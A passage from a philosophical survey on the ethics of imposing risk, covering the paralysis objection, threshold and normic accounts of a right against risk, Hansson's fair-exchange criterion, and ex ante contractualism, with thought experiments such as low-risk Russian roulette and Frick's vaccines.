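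The philosopher James Lenman holds that effects which even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee are usually irrelevant to whether an act is permissible. MacAskill and Mogensen ask what "foresee" means. If it requires certainty, the rule permits reckless endangerment. If it requires a probability above some fixed level, the rule seems to imply that pressing a button with a chance just below that level of killing a million people is no more troubling than pressing one with the same chance of killing one person. This is a good objection to a fixed cut-off, but Lenman could say that an effect is foreseeable if the evidence suggests that the act makes it more likely. The shopper has no evidence that driving makes future deaths more likely than staying at home would.

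Other people's choices also come between the shopping trip and most of the later harms. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that an arms dealer should not sell weapons to a dictator who will use them to murder civilians, even if a competitor will make the sale otherwise. The dealer seems to do harm even though the dictator's choices intervene. This case is also a problem for the revised version of Lenman's rule, since the sale doesn't make the murders more likely. But the dealer, unlike the shopper, knows what harm someone else will go on to do.

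The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* gives a case closer to the shopper's. Eric is driving to a bank to rob it. You cut him off in traffic without knowing his plan, so he arrives a few minutes late and the robbery goes slightly differently. In one sense you caused the robbery that took place, but it would be strange to say that you violated the constraint against harming.

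The same essay argues that MacAskill and Mogensen don't show that the reasons against harming are strong enough to support their conclusion. Most lives contain a lot of good, so the benefits of changing who exists might outweigh the harms even if harms count for much more. The essay adds that having a child also leads to countless unforeseeable harms, but most non-consequentialists who have thought carefully about having children consider it permissible.

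The point about benefits works against the dice but not against the main argument, which compares acting with doing nothing. Suppose either choice leads to 1,000 units of unforeseeable benefit and 100 units of harm, and that harm counts ten times as heavily if you do it:

- acting: 1,000 − 10 × 100 = 0
- doing nothing: 1,000 − 100 = 900

Doing nothing is better by 900 however large the benefits are, because the benefits are the same either way. The comparison with having children is better, though it mainly confirms that something in the argument is wrong.

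Sitting still also does not obviously avoid doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you stay there until she suffocates, it is hard to say you merely allowed her to die. MacAskill and Mogensen think such cases are unusual, but they admit they are not sure what makes this one different.

They prefer to question the seventh step. The foreseeable benefits of a shopping trip are tiny compared with its long-run effects, but this may not be true of an attempt to improve the long-run future, for example by making human extinction less likely. Non-consequentialists could therefore avoid paralysis by devoting their lives to such work. This is extremely demanding, since they would not be permitted to do anything else. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum also objects that such work would not avoid paralysis. If humanity survives for longer, there will be many more harms as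 well as many more benefits, and non-consequentialists are supposed to give the harms more weight. That objection seems right about preventing extinction, but it is less clear that it applies to making future lives better without making them more numerous.

Someone who accepts McCarthy's view of rights can give a simpler reply. For any particular person, now or in the future, the shopping trip is as likely to help as to harm in unforeseeable ways, so it doesn't worsen anyone's prospects. If people have a right only against acts that worsen their prospects, the long-run effects of the trip infringe nobody's rights.

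MacAskill and Mogensen deny that this is enough, using a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose computer prevents it from braking for a pedestrian if stopping would kill a greater number of patients on board. Everyone is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance improves everyone's prospects, yet they think it would be wrong for the town to use it. Many people will agree, but the town would be choosing a machine that it knows will run people over in certain circumstances, while the shopper has no idea how her trip might lead to anyone's death.

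Thomson cannot give this reply, because her Harm Thesis gives people claims against harm that nobody could have foreseen. The shopper may therefore infringe the claims of people who die generations from now, unless Thomson can say that the later drivers cause those deaths and the shopper does not. That would be a problem for her, because she rejected the Risk Thesis partly for giving claims to too many people.

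## Limiting the right to high risks

Someone who finds it absurd that making toast infringes a right can hold that people have a right only against high risks. Thomson rejected this view, the High-Risk Thesis, because she saw no reason to draw the line between high and low risks in one place rather than another. But the thesis is an obvious reply to the paralysis objection. If the right covers only high risks, A needs no justification for exposing his neighbour to the risk from his toaster, and owes the neighbour nothing afterwards.

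Song (2017), in *High Risks, Rights and Permissibility*, outlines a defence of the thesis, which Song developed in an article two years later. On this view, people have a *prima facie* right against high risks, and someone may permissibly impose such a risk if any one of three conditions holds:

- The person exposed to the risk consents to it.
- Imposing the risk is expected to prevent a disaster.
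- Other people may impose the same risk on the agent.

McCarthy allows any sufficiently large benefit to justify a risk, but Song requires a particular kind of justification. The third condition, as stated in the 2017 outline, is too permissive, because a town that let everyone play Russian roulette on their sleeping neighbours would satisfy it. A defender of the condition would have to explain what makes an exchange of risks fair.

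Song also argues that recognising a right against high risks would raise people's expectations of one another, give them better incentives and so increase total utility. This suggests a reply to Thomson. A town needs some speed limit and can reasonably choose one that works well, even if nothing about cars makes 30 miles an hour special. But someone choosing rules by their results would have no reason to permit low-risk roulette, which does almost no good, just because it falls below the risk limit. The argument seems to support separate rules for different activities more than a single risk limit for all of them.

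Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, concludes that the paralysis objection seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold. McCarthy is more forgiving of the lack of such an account, since his own theory leaves to intuition how much good justifies an infringement. His main complaint is that the threshold is unnecessary. If small risks need only small justifications, he sees no reason to add a threshold below which they need none.

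### Adding more revolvers

Suppose the right covers only risks of death of at least one in 500,000. Low-risk roulette, with its 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, carries a risk of one in 600,000, so A infringes no right of B's. If A had chosen from 83,333 revolvers, the risk would have been just above the threshold and he would have infringed B's right. Adding one more empty revolver would have brought the risk below the threshold, but it is hard to believe that B's complaint depends on that extra gun.

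Lowering the threshold doesn't help. With 200,000 revolvers, the risk falls to one in 1.2 million, which is less than the one in a million risk from McCarthy's Sunday drive. Any probability threshold low enough to forbid this game would also forbid the drive, because the drive is more likely to kill someone.

A defender of the High-Risk Thesis could say that low-risk roulette is wrong but infringes no right. This position is consistent, but it weakens the case for the thesis. Whatever makes low-risk roulette wrong presumably also helps make the ordinary game wrong, so we would have less need for a right against high risks to explain why the ordinary game is wrong.

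### The pond and the river

The other standard problem involves distributed risk, which is a small risk to each of many people that makes harm to at least one of them likely. In an example of McCarthy's, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical without paying for safe disposal. He can dump it in a pond that he shares with one neighbour, or in a river with a million people living downstream. With the probabilities that Smith uses, and a threshold of one in 500,000, the options compare as follows:

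| | Pond | River |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Risk to each person | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected number of victims | 0.001 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one victim | 0.1% | about 63% |
| Rights infringed, on the High-Risk Thesis | 1 | 0 |

The chance that any given person downstream escapes harm is 999,999 in a million. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one person is harmed is

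1 − (999,999/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.632.

Smith gives approximately 64%, but the small difference doesn't affect the argument. Dumping the chemical in the river is far more dangerous overall, yet under the High-Risk Thesis only dumping it in the pond infringes a right. Other things being equal, the thesis therefore implies that dumping it in the river is preferable. Each person's risk is compared with the threshold separately, so risks below the threshold are excluded before they can be added together.

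The 63% figure depends on the risks being independent. If the chemical would harm either everyone downstream or nobody, the chance of any harm would be only one in a million, but all million people would suffer it. The expected number of victims would still be one, and under the High-Risk Thesis, there would still be no infringements.

In *Rights and Risk*, McKerlie (1986) uses a similar example about farmers and chemical waste to argue that no theory of rights can deal with risk satisfactorily. According to the Stockholm University project's explanation of his argument, a theory concerned with individual claims would require spreading a risk so thinly that no individual has a claim against it. Giving the group a right would avoid this, but it would conflict with the idea that rights belong to individuals. McKerlie notes that the farmers could transfer their farms to a single corporation,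 which would have a right against the dumping, but he thinks the dumping is objectionable even if they keep their farms. That seems right, because transferring the farms would not make the waste more dangerous.

McKerlie distinguishes the river example from two others in which the combined risk falls on one person. In the first, which David Lewis suggested to him, someone repeats an act that is below the threshold each time. Two games of low-risk roulette, for instance, give B about a one in 300,000 chance of dying, although neither game alone exceeds one in 500,000. In the second, several people each do something below the threshold to the same victim. McKerlie thinks it is easier to argue that these acts infringe rights. One could assess the whole series or conspiracy against the victim's claim. This isn't possible in the river example, where there is only one act and no single person bears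 the combined risk.

McCarthy concludes that each person downstream has a right against even a tiny risk, and that these rights together form a stronger constraint than the neighbour's right over the pond. He admits that the example is not decisive, because nobody has a complete theory of how rights add up. A defender of the High-Risk Thesis could also say that the river case is worse for reasons other than rights, such as its greater expected harm. This gives the right verdict, but the defender then concedes that a right against high risks cannot explain one of the clearest judgements about risk.

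### Intention and custom

McCarthy thinks low-risk roulette is wrong because the player intends to endanger B, and he argues that defenders of the High-Risk Thesis can't easily give this explanation. Philosophers who think it is harder to justify bringing about a bad result intentionally usually illustrate this with infringements of rights. If the principle covers only infringements, it doesn't apply to a game whose risk falls below the threshold, since under the thesis that game infringes no right against risk. McCarthy takes this as another reason to accept a right against every risk.

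Smith's cases of the man who plays because a third party offers him toast, and the man who makes toast only to endanger B, cast doubt on that explanation whichever thesis is true. It is also doubtful that the man who plays for toast intends the danger as a means. He would still have received his toast if someone had secretly replaced the bullet with a blank. Endangering B seems to contribute no more to his aim than the risk of fire contributes to ordinary toast-making. The danger would be a means if the third party insisted on it, but it is hard to believe that the game would be acceptable without that demand.

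Holm defends the related proposal that the player acts wrongly because one of his reasons for playing is that the game will endanger B. The same cases count against this, since the man who plays for toast has no such reason for playing.

Nozick suggested that some risky activities are acceptable because they are valuable or a normal part of people's lives. Smith replies that making toast would not become like Russian roulette if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and that playing Russian roulette on innocent people would not become acceptable if a society made it a cherished tradition, like the ritual killing in Shirley Jackson's story "The Lottery".

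### Measuring risk by how much the harm would need explaining

Smith keeps the High-Risk Thesis but replaces probabilistic risk with normic risk, which depends on how abnormal it would be for the act to lead to the outcome. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation involving something besides the act. Nozick had wondered whether the right approach to risk might begin from some consideration "perpendicular" to probability, and Smith's proposal does.

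If low-risk roulette kills B, the death needs no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and this one was as normal a place for it as any other. Smith compares this to a lottery in which the winning numbers are 10, 7, 13, 8, 25 and 19, a very improbable result that needs no more explanation than any other sequence. After a fatal toaster fire, however, we would want to know what started it, why it spread and why A neither put it out nor raised the alarm.

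To make this more precise, Smith ranks possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be, by how normal they are. The most normal worlds have rank zero, the next most normal have rank one, and so on. The abnormality of a harm, given an act, is then

(rank of the most normal worlds in which the act causes the harm) − (rank of the most normal worlds in which someone performs the act).

Suppose that A playing roulette on a neighbour, B, is strange enough that it first happens in worlds of rank four. Once A is playing, B's death needs no further explanation, so it also first happens at rank four. The abnormality of B's death is 4 − 4 = 0, so the normic risk is as high as possible. Making toast happens in worlds of rank zero. If a fatal fire first happens at rank three, its abnormality is 3 − 0 = 3.

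On the Normic High-Risk Thesis, people have a right against an act if the abnormality of its harming them is below some threshold. A threshold of two would give B a right against the game but not against the toast. Adding empty revolvers makes no difference, because B's death would still need no special explanation.

Smith thinks our ordinary concept of risk covers both probabilistic and normic risk, which would explain a tension in our reactions to low-risk roulette. Doubling the number of revolvers halves the probability that B will die, and this may make the game less bad, but no amount of doubling makes it equivalent to making toast.

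### Why a high risk to a group implies a high risk to a member

On this ranking, normic risks also cannot add up to a high risk for a group while remaining low for each member, as probabilities can. Any world in which someone downstream is harmed is one in which a particular person is harmed, so the most normal world in which anyone is harmed is also the most normal world in which some particular person is. If harm to three people, taken one at a time, has an abnormality of 3, 4 and 5, then harm to at least one of them has an abnormality of 3, the lowest of these numbers.

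Whether the man infringes anyone's rights by dumping the chemical in the river therefore depends on details missing from the original example. Smith first supposes that people who use the water in ordinary ways will be exposed to varying amounts of the chemical, and that the highest amounts are harmful. Harm to any particular person would then need no special explanation. The same is true of the pond, so the man infringes one right if he dumps the chemical there and a million if he dumps it in the river.

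That is the expected verdict, but counting infringements is not a reliable way to reach it. Suppose A must either play ordinary Russian roulette on one person or play it on ten people, with a revolver chosen from a billion for each of the ten. The second choice infringes ten rights and the first only one, yet the second is obviously better. Smith could say that probability affects how serious each infringement is, but then he needs probability to compare acts that infringe rights, even if normalcy determines which acts infringe them.

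Smith also considers a river with a high fence around it, where trespassers face prosecution. If a person downstream were harmed, there would have to be an explanation of how they got past the fence and why they took the risk. The normic risk to each person is therefore low, so the normic risk to the group is low too, even if there is a 64% chance that somebody will climb the fence and be harmed. If the pond is unprotected, the Normic High-Risk Thesis may then favour the river. Smith accepts this result and says that anyone who thinks the river is always worse should appeal to something besides a right against risk, because only a right against every risk would support that verdict.

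This leaves him with a serious problem. We may need an explanation of why Jones climbed the fence, but with a million people nearby, we hardly need one of why somebody did. If so, harm to some member of the group can be normal even though harm to each particular member would be abnormal, and the ranking doesn't accurately measure the need for explanation.

Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson made a related objection in 2024, that risks "add up". Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, replies that reinterpreting the normic theory, especially its idea of maximal risk, can avoid their criticisms "to an extent". Their debate concerns risk in general, but the objection also matters for rights because Smith's solution to the problem of distributed risk depends on normic risks not adding up.

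### Harms that are likely but abnormal

One person can also face a harm that is both likely and abnormal. Suppose B lives beside a factory with 10,000 safety valves. Each has an independent one in 10,000 chance of failing when the owner starts the machinery, and a single failure would kill B. The chance of death is again about 63%. But any failure would need a special explanation, such as a crack in that valve, so B's death is abnormal. Taken alone, the Normic High-Risk Thesis would therefore imply, very implausibly, that the owner infringes no right of B's by starting the machinery.

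Smith notes that someone could accept both versions of the High-Risk Thesis, so that an act infringes a right if either its probabilistic or its normic risk is high. This would protect B, since 63% is high on any reasonable threshold. It would not help with the fenced river, where both risks are low for each individual. It would also require choosing a probability threshold again, although less would depend on the choice because the normic thesis would already cover low-risk roulette.

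Decision theory raises a similar problem, because people want to ignore some remote possibilities but cannot easily say which. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith uses normic risk to identify the possibilities that someone may legitimately ignore. Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson raised three objections to the resulting theory. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers them and suggests ways to modify the theory. Even a successful defence would not show that people have rights against normic risks, since a possibility that someone may ignore when making their own decisions might still matter to the person it endangers.

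### What belongs in the description of the act

The normic risk of an act depends on how we describe the act. A fatal fire would be abnormal if A "makes toast", but not if he "makes toast with a frayed cord in a kitchen full of gas". Similarly, if the bullet has settled in a different chamber and we include this in the description of roulette, B's death would need a special explanation. Smith says the relevant descriptions are fairly clear in his examples, but admits that a complete theory would need a more principled way to choose them.

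A natural proposal is to include whatever the agent has evidence for. A would then infringe B's right if he had noticed the gas, but not if the danger was undetectable. This would also distinguish normic risk from the modal account of risk, on which a harm is riskier the less the actual world would have to change for it to occur. *Three conceptions of risk* explains that the two accounts differ because the actual world is not maximally normal. If A's wiring had an undetectable fault, he might come very close to starting a fire, even though the fire would be abnormal. But the proposal would make rights depend on the agent's evidence, as they do on Zimmerman's view, and someone who thinks victims have claims against unforeseeable harm will object.

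Even if we settle how to describe the act, the appeal to normic risk faces another problem. Suppose A aims a fully loaded revolver at B's head and pulls the trigger, relying on a safety catch that fails once in 600,000 times. If the gun fires, that needs explaining, because the catch should have held. The normic risk therefore seems low, as it is when someone makes toast. But A's act hardly seems better than low-risk roulette, which carries the same probability of death. Smith might say that an occasional failure is a normal outcome of using such a catch, but then an occasional electrical fault might also be a normal outcome of using a toaster.

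A coal fire presents the opposite problem. The amount of smoke that reaches each neighbour varies, and on a still evening someone with weak lungs might breathe in enough to have a fatal asthma attack. By Smith's reasoning about the unfenced river, such a death might need no special explanation, and lighting the fire would then infringe the neighbours' rights. This suggests that the normic account doesn't exempt all the everyday activities that the High-Risk Thesis was meant to permit, though some people will welcome the conclusion about pollution.

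### Why people would have a right against normic risk

The account fits our judgements about roulette and toast, which is some evidence for it, but this doesn't explain why the need for a special explanation should matter to B. Smith leaves this question mostly open, though he offers an answer based on responsibility that he calls speculative. If A's toast-making leads to B's death, the death is partly due to other factors, such as faulty wiring, that A neither knew about nor controlled, so A is not fully responsible for it. If B dies in low-risk roulette, A is fully responsible, however unlikely the death was.

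The contrast is plausible, but ignorance and lack of control cannot explain it, because the roulette player doesn't know or control where the bullet is either. The difference must be that faulty wiring interferes with what A is doing, while the position of the bullet is part of the game he chose to play. A also chose to rely on the safety catch, and he would seem fully responsible if it failed and he killed B. If he would be, someone can be fully responsible for a death even when the normic risk of it was not high.

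The argument also concerns responsibility for actual harm. In a pure risk imposition, B survives, so there is no harm for A to be responsible for. Smith would need to explain why B has a claim against A now because A would have been fully responsible if B had died. Smith could answer that A has no right to make B's survival depend on a gamble A has chosen. This resembles Oberdiek's remark about claiming authority over another person's life, and it seems closer to what is wrong with roulette than whether B's death would need a special explanation. But it would also apply to the gun with the safety catch, so it doesn't support a right that depends on normic risk alone.

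## Fair exchange of risk and justification to each person

Defenders of a threshold judge an act by how dangerous it is, measured either by the probability of harm or by how much explanation the harm would need if it occurred. Hansson thinks no measure of danger could settle whether someone may impose a risk, because it also matters who bears the risk and what she gets in return. Like McCarthy, he starts from a right against every risk. He then argues that others may override this right when the risk is part of a fair exchange.

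### Certain outcomes and mixtures of outcomes

Suppose we can use a moral theory to judge sending a heavy load over a bridge that will hold, and over one that will fall. An engineer has to decide whether to send the load over a bridge with a 50% chance of falling, which is a mixture of the two cases. Hansson argues that our judgments of the two certain cases don't determine how to judge the uncertain one, and that none of the main families of moral theory supplies a plausible way to judge it.

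A utilitarian could judge the engineer by what happens. If she doesn't reinforce the bridge and it holds, she acted rightly. Hansson objects that this conflicts with ordinary judgement and gives her no guidance, since she has to decide before she knows the result. The usual alternative is to maximise expected utility. Chance evens out over many road accidents, but Hansson points out that no number of other decisions would even out a nuclear war. To show again that maximising expected utility ignores who bears the risk, he imagines a polluting plant in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population outweigh the total health risk, although the neighbours bear all the risk and get little of the benefit.

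Hansson's last complaint is mainly about utilitarianism itself rather than about risk. The theory extends quite smoothly to risky acts, and a utilitarian would also let the plant make its neighbours ill with certainty if other people gained enough.

Theories of duties and rights are hard to extend to risk, since they must either forbid driving or borrow a threshold from outside the theory. Contract theories, which appeal to agreement, look more promising, but if everyone affected must actually consent, you can veto my driving and I can veto your coal fire, and soon nobody can do anything. John Rawls asked instead what people would agree to in a fair initial situation, but people reason differently about risk. One person might want to avoid the worst possible result and another to get the best average, and Hansson thinks nobody has shown that they would agree. If we stipulate that they all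 follow the same rule, that rule determines what they agree to, and the contract adds little.

Hansson traces these failures to an assumption that probabilities and the values of the certain outcomes are all we need to know. He thinks agency, intention and consent matter too. For example, it matters whether I risk my own life or yours to earn myself a fortune. His view seems right about McCarthy's two cases, the Sunday drive and the game of roulette, which have the same probability of the same death.

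### From a veto to a fair exchange

Hansson therefore asks when others may override a person's right not to be exposed to risk. He speaks of overriding the right rather than cancelling it, so someone who permissibly imposes a risk could still owe something afterwards. He reaches his answer by revising a series of rules.

The simplest rule permits a risk whenever its total benefit exceeds its total expected harm, no matter who receives the benefit. Suppose the Swedish plant brings $1 to each of ten million people, including 1,000 neighbours whom it also exposes to $2,000 of expected harm each. The total benefit is $10 million and the total expected harm is $2 million, so the rule permits the plant, although each neighbour is $1,999 worse off in expectation.

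An obvious correction is to require that the benefit go to the person who bears the risk. This would protect the neighbours, but it would also prohibit all traffic, because Hansson and the strangers who drive around Stockholm gain nothing from each other's driving.

He next allows people to exchange the same risk. If everyone may drive, each person bears the risk from other drivers and gets to drive in return. In the town from the earlier example, 10,000 drivers each impose $50 of expected harm a year, spread across 20,000 residents. Each resident bears $25 a year in total, so anyone who values a year's driving at more than that gains. Residents who don't drive may gain as well, because ambulances and delivery vans use the same roads.

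This still doesn't cover exchanges of different risks. Suppose you live near a factory whose product you never use, and you use a product made in a distant factory. Someone who lives near the distant factory uses the product made near you. Each of you benefits from a risk the other bears, so Hansson allows a risk if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

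Finally, Hansson imagines a society in which one class lives safely and the other does all the dangerous work. The workers are only slightly better off than they would be outside society, but that is enough for the rule to permit the arrangement. He therefore adds that the system must be equitable, which means that each person exposed to risk receives a fair share of the advantages.

If the plant's neighbours gain nothing from comparable risks that other people bear, the plant must not operate as it stands. It could pay each neighbour $2,500, which would make them all better off and still leave $7.5 million for everyone else. Hansson's rule provides no formula for deciding whether $2,500 is a fair share.

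Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, points out that the standard treatment of risk fits oddly with mainstream economics. Risk analysts routinely count a gain to one person as outweighing a loss to another who hasn't consented, whereas economists generally refuse to. Both approaches disadvantage a poor woman. Economists won't endorse a transfer to her from rich people who object, but risk analysts will let the same people endanger her for their own benefit.

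### Setting the terms of the bargain

Hansson calls his criterion preliminary, and Steigleder thinks that work on which risks are compatible with people's rights still consists only of sketches. What the criterion permits depends largely on what counts as one system. If the system is everything risky that a society permits, nearly everyone is better off with it than without it, and adding low-risk roulette would hardly change that. But if each activity has to pass separately, both factories fail, because neither benefits its own neighbours.

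A better test is probably to compare the whole set of permissions with other sets that the society could adopt. Closing both factories would make both neighbourhoods worse off, while forbidding roulette would make almost everyone better off. But even this test gives the wrong answer if residents value playing roulette enough. Suppose every resident would pay $200 to play a game that imposes $17 of expected harm on someone else, and they all take equal turns as player and target. Everyone would gain from allowing the game, so Hansson would need a different objection to it, perhaps one based on intentions and consent, which he says also matter.

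It is also unclear who decides whether the system works to someone's advantage. Hansson himself objects to hypothetical agreement because people reason differently about risk, and a cautious person may sincerely think a bargain is bad when her neighbour thinks it is good. If each person judges for herself, she regains a veto. But Hansson is hardly treating her as the "sovereign individual" he describes if somebody else judges for her. In the 2000 talk, he sensibly argues that political bargaining suits decisions about risk better than expert calculation, but a majority could still overrule her judgment.

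A resident might reject the bargain because she never drives, grows her own food and would prefer a town without cars. Her permission to drive may not be worth $25 a year to her, since she will never use it. The drivers also put her at risk while she poses no such risk to them, and the legal scholar George Fletcher based a theory of accident liability on this kind of imbalance. Paying her the $25, or somewhat more, seems a reasonable solution. If she refuses the money as well, Hansson must either let her stop the traffic or allow other people's interests to override her right. He says that a right against risk should give way only for the person's own benefit "barring exceptional cases", but one resident's refusal is hardly an exceptional case.

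### Comparing complaints one at a time

Hansson thinks we must give sufficient reasons for exposing a particular person, whom he calls Ms Smith, to a risk, not just show that the risk is acceptable in itself. Contractualists make a similar demand, but they don't require that Ms Smith come out ahead. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it, and people may object only for personal reasons, such as what they themselves stand to lose. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of people a mild headache. We should save Ann, because nobody else has a complaint nearly as strong, and contractualists don't add the others' complaints together.

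Real choices are seldom so clear. Even a gun aimed at your head might misfire, as Barbara Fried (2015) observes in a passage Rüger quotes from *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* Contractualists therefore have to say how strong a complaint about a mere risk is. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) proposes discounting a person's complaint about a harm by how unlikely she is to suffer it. Philosophers call this *ex ante* contractualism, because it judges acts by the prospects people have before anyone knows the result. The rival *ex post* view judges them by the complaints people will have afterwards.

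Frick's main cases concern a virus that will kill one million children unless they receive a vaccine. In Rüger's combined version, there are three vaccines:

- The *paralysing vaccine* saves every child but leaves each with one permanently paralysed leg.
- The *chancy vaccine* gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others.
- The *selective vaccine* leaves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail for 1,000 children, whom we can already identify by their genes.

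Frick compares the paralysing and chancy vaccines by thinking about one child at a time. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to Ann, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The paralysing vaccine gives her 8, while the chancy vaccine gives her an expected

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99.

Anyone who cared only about Ann, or only about any other child, would choose the chancy vaccine. If we choose it, we can expect about 1,000 children to die, and at least one almost certainly will. Frick thinks we could still tell each child that we did what was best for him or her, given what we knew. Someone who considers only the complaints children have once the results are known would choose the paralysing vaccine, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one who loses the use of a leg.

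We cannot say the same thing to the 1,000 children for whom the selective vaccine will certainly fail. Using Rüger's scale, and counting a complaint as the expected value that a child loses, the choices between pairs of vaccines come out as follows:

| Choice | Strongest complaint against each vaccine | Frick's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysing or chancy | Paralysing: 9.99 − 8 = 1.99. Chancy: none. | Chancy |
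| Paralysing or selective | Paralysing: 10 − 8 = 2. Selective: 8 − 0 = 8. | Paralysing |
| Chancy or selective | Chancy: 10 − 9.99 = 0.01. Selective: 9.99 − 0 = 9.99. | Chancy |

Frick's *ex ante* contractualism can distinguish between the chancy and selective vaccines even though they have the same expected number of deaths, which is an advantage of the view. It does less well once someone has been harmed. Endörfer argues that it cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. If a practice was justifiable to a person given her prospects, it is hard to see what complaint she has when it harms her.

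Contractualists and Hansson agree about the Swedish plant, since a neighbour's complaint about $2,000 of expected harm is far stronger than anyone's complaint about losing $1. They may disagree about a plant that makes a drug some patients need to stay alive. If each neighbour faces only a tiny risk, a patient has a much stronger complaint, and a contractualist would permit the plant even if the neighbours gained nothing from it. That seems the better verdict, though Hansson could also reach it if the neighbours might one day need such a drug.

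### Wronging someone who comes to no harm

Contractualism also offers an account of what is wrong with pure risk imposition. As *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* explains, Rahul Kumar held in 2015 that we wrong a person when we fail to treat her as someone to whom we owe justification. A man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping woman fails to treat her this way whether or not the gun fires. On Kumar's account, this failure explains why she has a complaint and why only she can forgive him.

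The account fits less well when a person's attitude towards others doesn't match how he treats them. A driver may think hard about what he owes to pedestrians, wrongly conclude that he is sober enough to drive, and get home without hitting anyone. He seems to have wronged the people he passed, although he took the need to justify himself seriously. A man who makes toast in complete indifference to his neighbours doesn't seem to wrong them by making it. Kumar's idea works better if the test is whether the agent could justify the act to the other person, whatever he was thinking at the time.

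But this depends on which risks people can justify to each other, and discounting harms by their probability leads to the same awkward result about low-risk roulette as McCarthy's calculation. If people can complain only about expected losses, the rich man may play. A contractualist can reply that the sleeper may reasonably object to a stranger using her life for his amusement, however small the danger. Scanlon's theory allows this objection because it doesn't limit personal reasons to losses of well-being, but then the harm discounted by its probability would not measure her whole complaint.

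### Whether discounting brings back the sum

Fried doubts that contractualists can deal with risk without adopting the kind of theory they oppose. She argues that many of their principles reduce to "aggregation by a different name". The others work only in a few odd cases, and would rule out all action if applied to ordinary conduct that carries some risk. This dilemma arises with the vaccines. Unless we discount complaints, a single likely death rules out the chancy vaccine, and similar reasoning would rule out most traffic. But if we discount them, we seem to get the verdicts of a cost-benefit analysis.

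Rüger has a case that supports Fried's charge. A villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, which will kill the hostage inside, or at the heavy ones, which will permanently disfigure the other 25 and reduce each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so that each hostage is equally likely to be in the ordinary one. Each hostage's expected well-being is then:

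- if he shoots at the ordinary box: 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62
- if he shoots at the heavy boxes: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52

Frick's view implies that you should let the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box. With only 20 hostages, it would imply the opposite, even though the injury each person might suffer would be the same. This looks very much like adding up small harms until they outweigh a death.

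The reply is that the two methods agree here only because all the hostages have the same prospects, so whatever is best for each person also produces the largest total. When prospects differ, the methods can disagree. On Rüger's scale, the selective vaccine produces a total well-being of 9.99 million and the paralysing vaccine 8 million. A cost-benefit analyst would choose the selective vaccine, but Frick would choose the paralysing one because of what the 1,000 doomed children would lose.

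Another of Frick's cases illustrates the same point. Jones is trapped in a mine and will certainly die unless we pay for a rescue. With the same money we could reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because nobody else's complaint is as strong as his. But he concedes that his view would go too far if there were 1,000 other miners, so that reducing their risk would save 20 lives on average. He thinks we should then also consider the total loss of life, which is a non-contractualist reason.

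Rüger objects that a theory loses much of its value if its defenders can turn to other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that *ex ante* contractualism identifies important considerations even if it isn't a complete ethics of risk. John's less demanding standard seems more reasonable. Frick's concession still partly supports Fried, because the discounted view stays clearly different from a sum only by ignoring numbers that eventually seem to matter.

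*Ex ante* contractualists might answer the glass-box case by discounting complaints only for objective risk, as *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes, and not for uncertainty about facts that are already settled. The hostage behind ordinary glass will certainly die if the villain shoots at that box, so her complaint would apparently keep its full strength. But a sleeper would then have no complaint at all if the revolver aimed at them had already stopped at an empty chamber. Thomson faced the same difficulty.

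In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Joe Horton (2020) uses cases that involve risk and several decisions to argue against a more moderate view, partial aggregation. On this view, enough cases of paralysis can outweigh one death, but no number of migraines can. Suppose, as a simple example, that you can cure a stranger's migraine by a method that exposes Jones to a one in a million chance of death. This seems permissible, since people take similar risks when they drive to the pharmacy. If you do this a million times, Jones has about a 63% chance of dying. But if you faced a single choice between exposing Jones to that 63% risk and leaving a million migraines uncured, partial aggregation would probably require you to protect him. Whether you may impose this risk on Jones thus seems to depend on whether you make one decision or a million.

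Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that Horton's challenge doesn't depend on risk, because the same arguments apply when every outcome is certain. Partial aggregation instead conflicts with principles about choices over time, which Wu argues we should reject because they also conflict with plausible judgements elsewhere. For example, it may be reasonable to exchange a career in law for a very different one in music, and later to exchange music for a slightly worse-paid career in law, although nobody should make both exchanges at once.

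This is a good defence of partial aggregation in general, but it is less convincing in Jones's case. When you reach the last few migraines, he has survived all the earlier risks, and the next treatment endangers him no more than the first did. A contractualist who thinks you should have stopped long before must explain why Jones may now complain about a risk that was once too small to count.

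## Constraints on killing when the facts are uncertain

The treatments that endanger Jones raise a question about duties as well as complaints. Many non-consequentialists think that everyone has a duty not to kill innocent people, and absolutists add that no benefit could justify breaking it. But a marksman who accepts this duty may still not know whether to shoot a man standing beside a terrorist, because the man could be a bodyguard or only a passer-by. The marksman has to act before he can find out, so he needs to know what he ought to do in the evidence-relative sense, that is, given his evidence.

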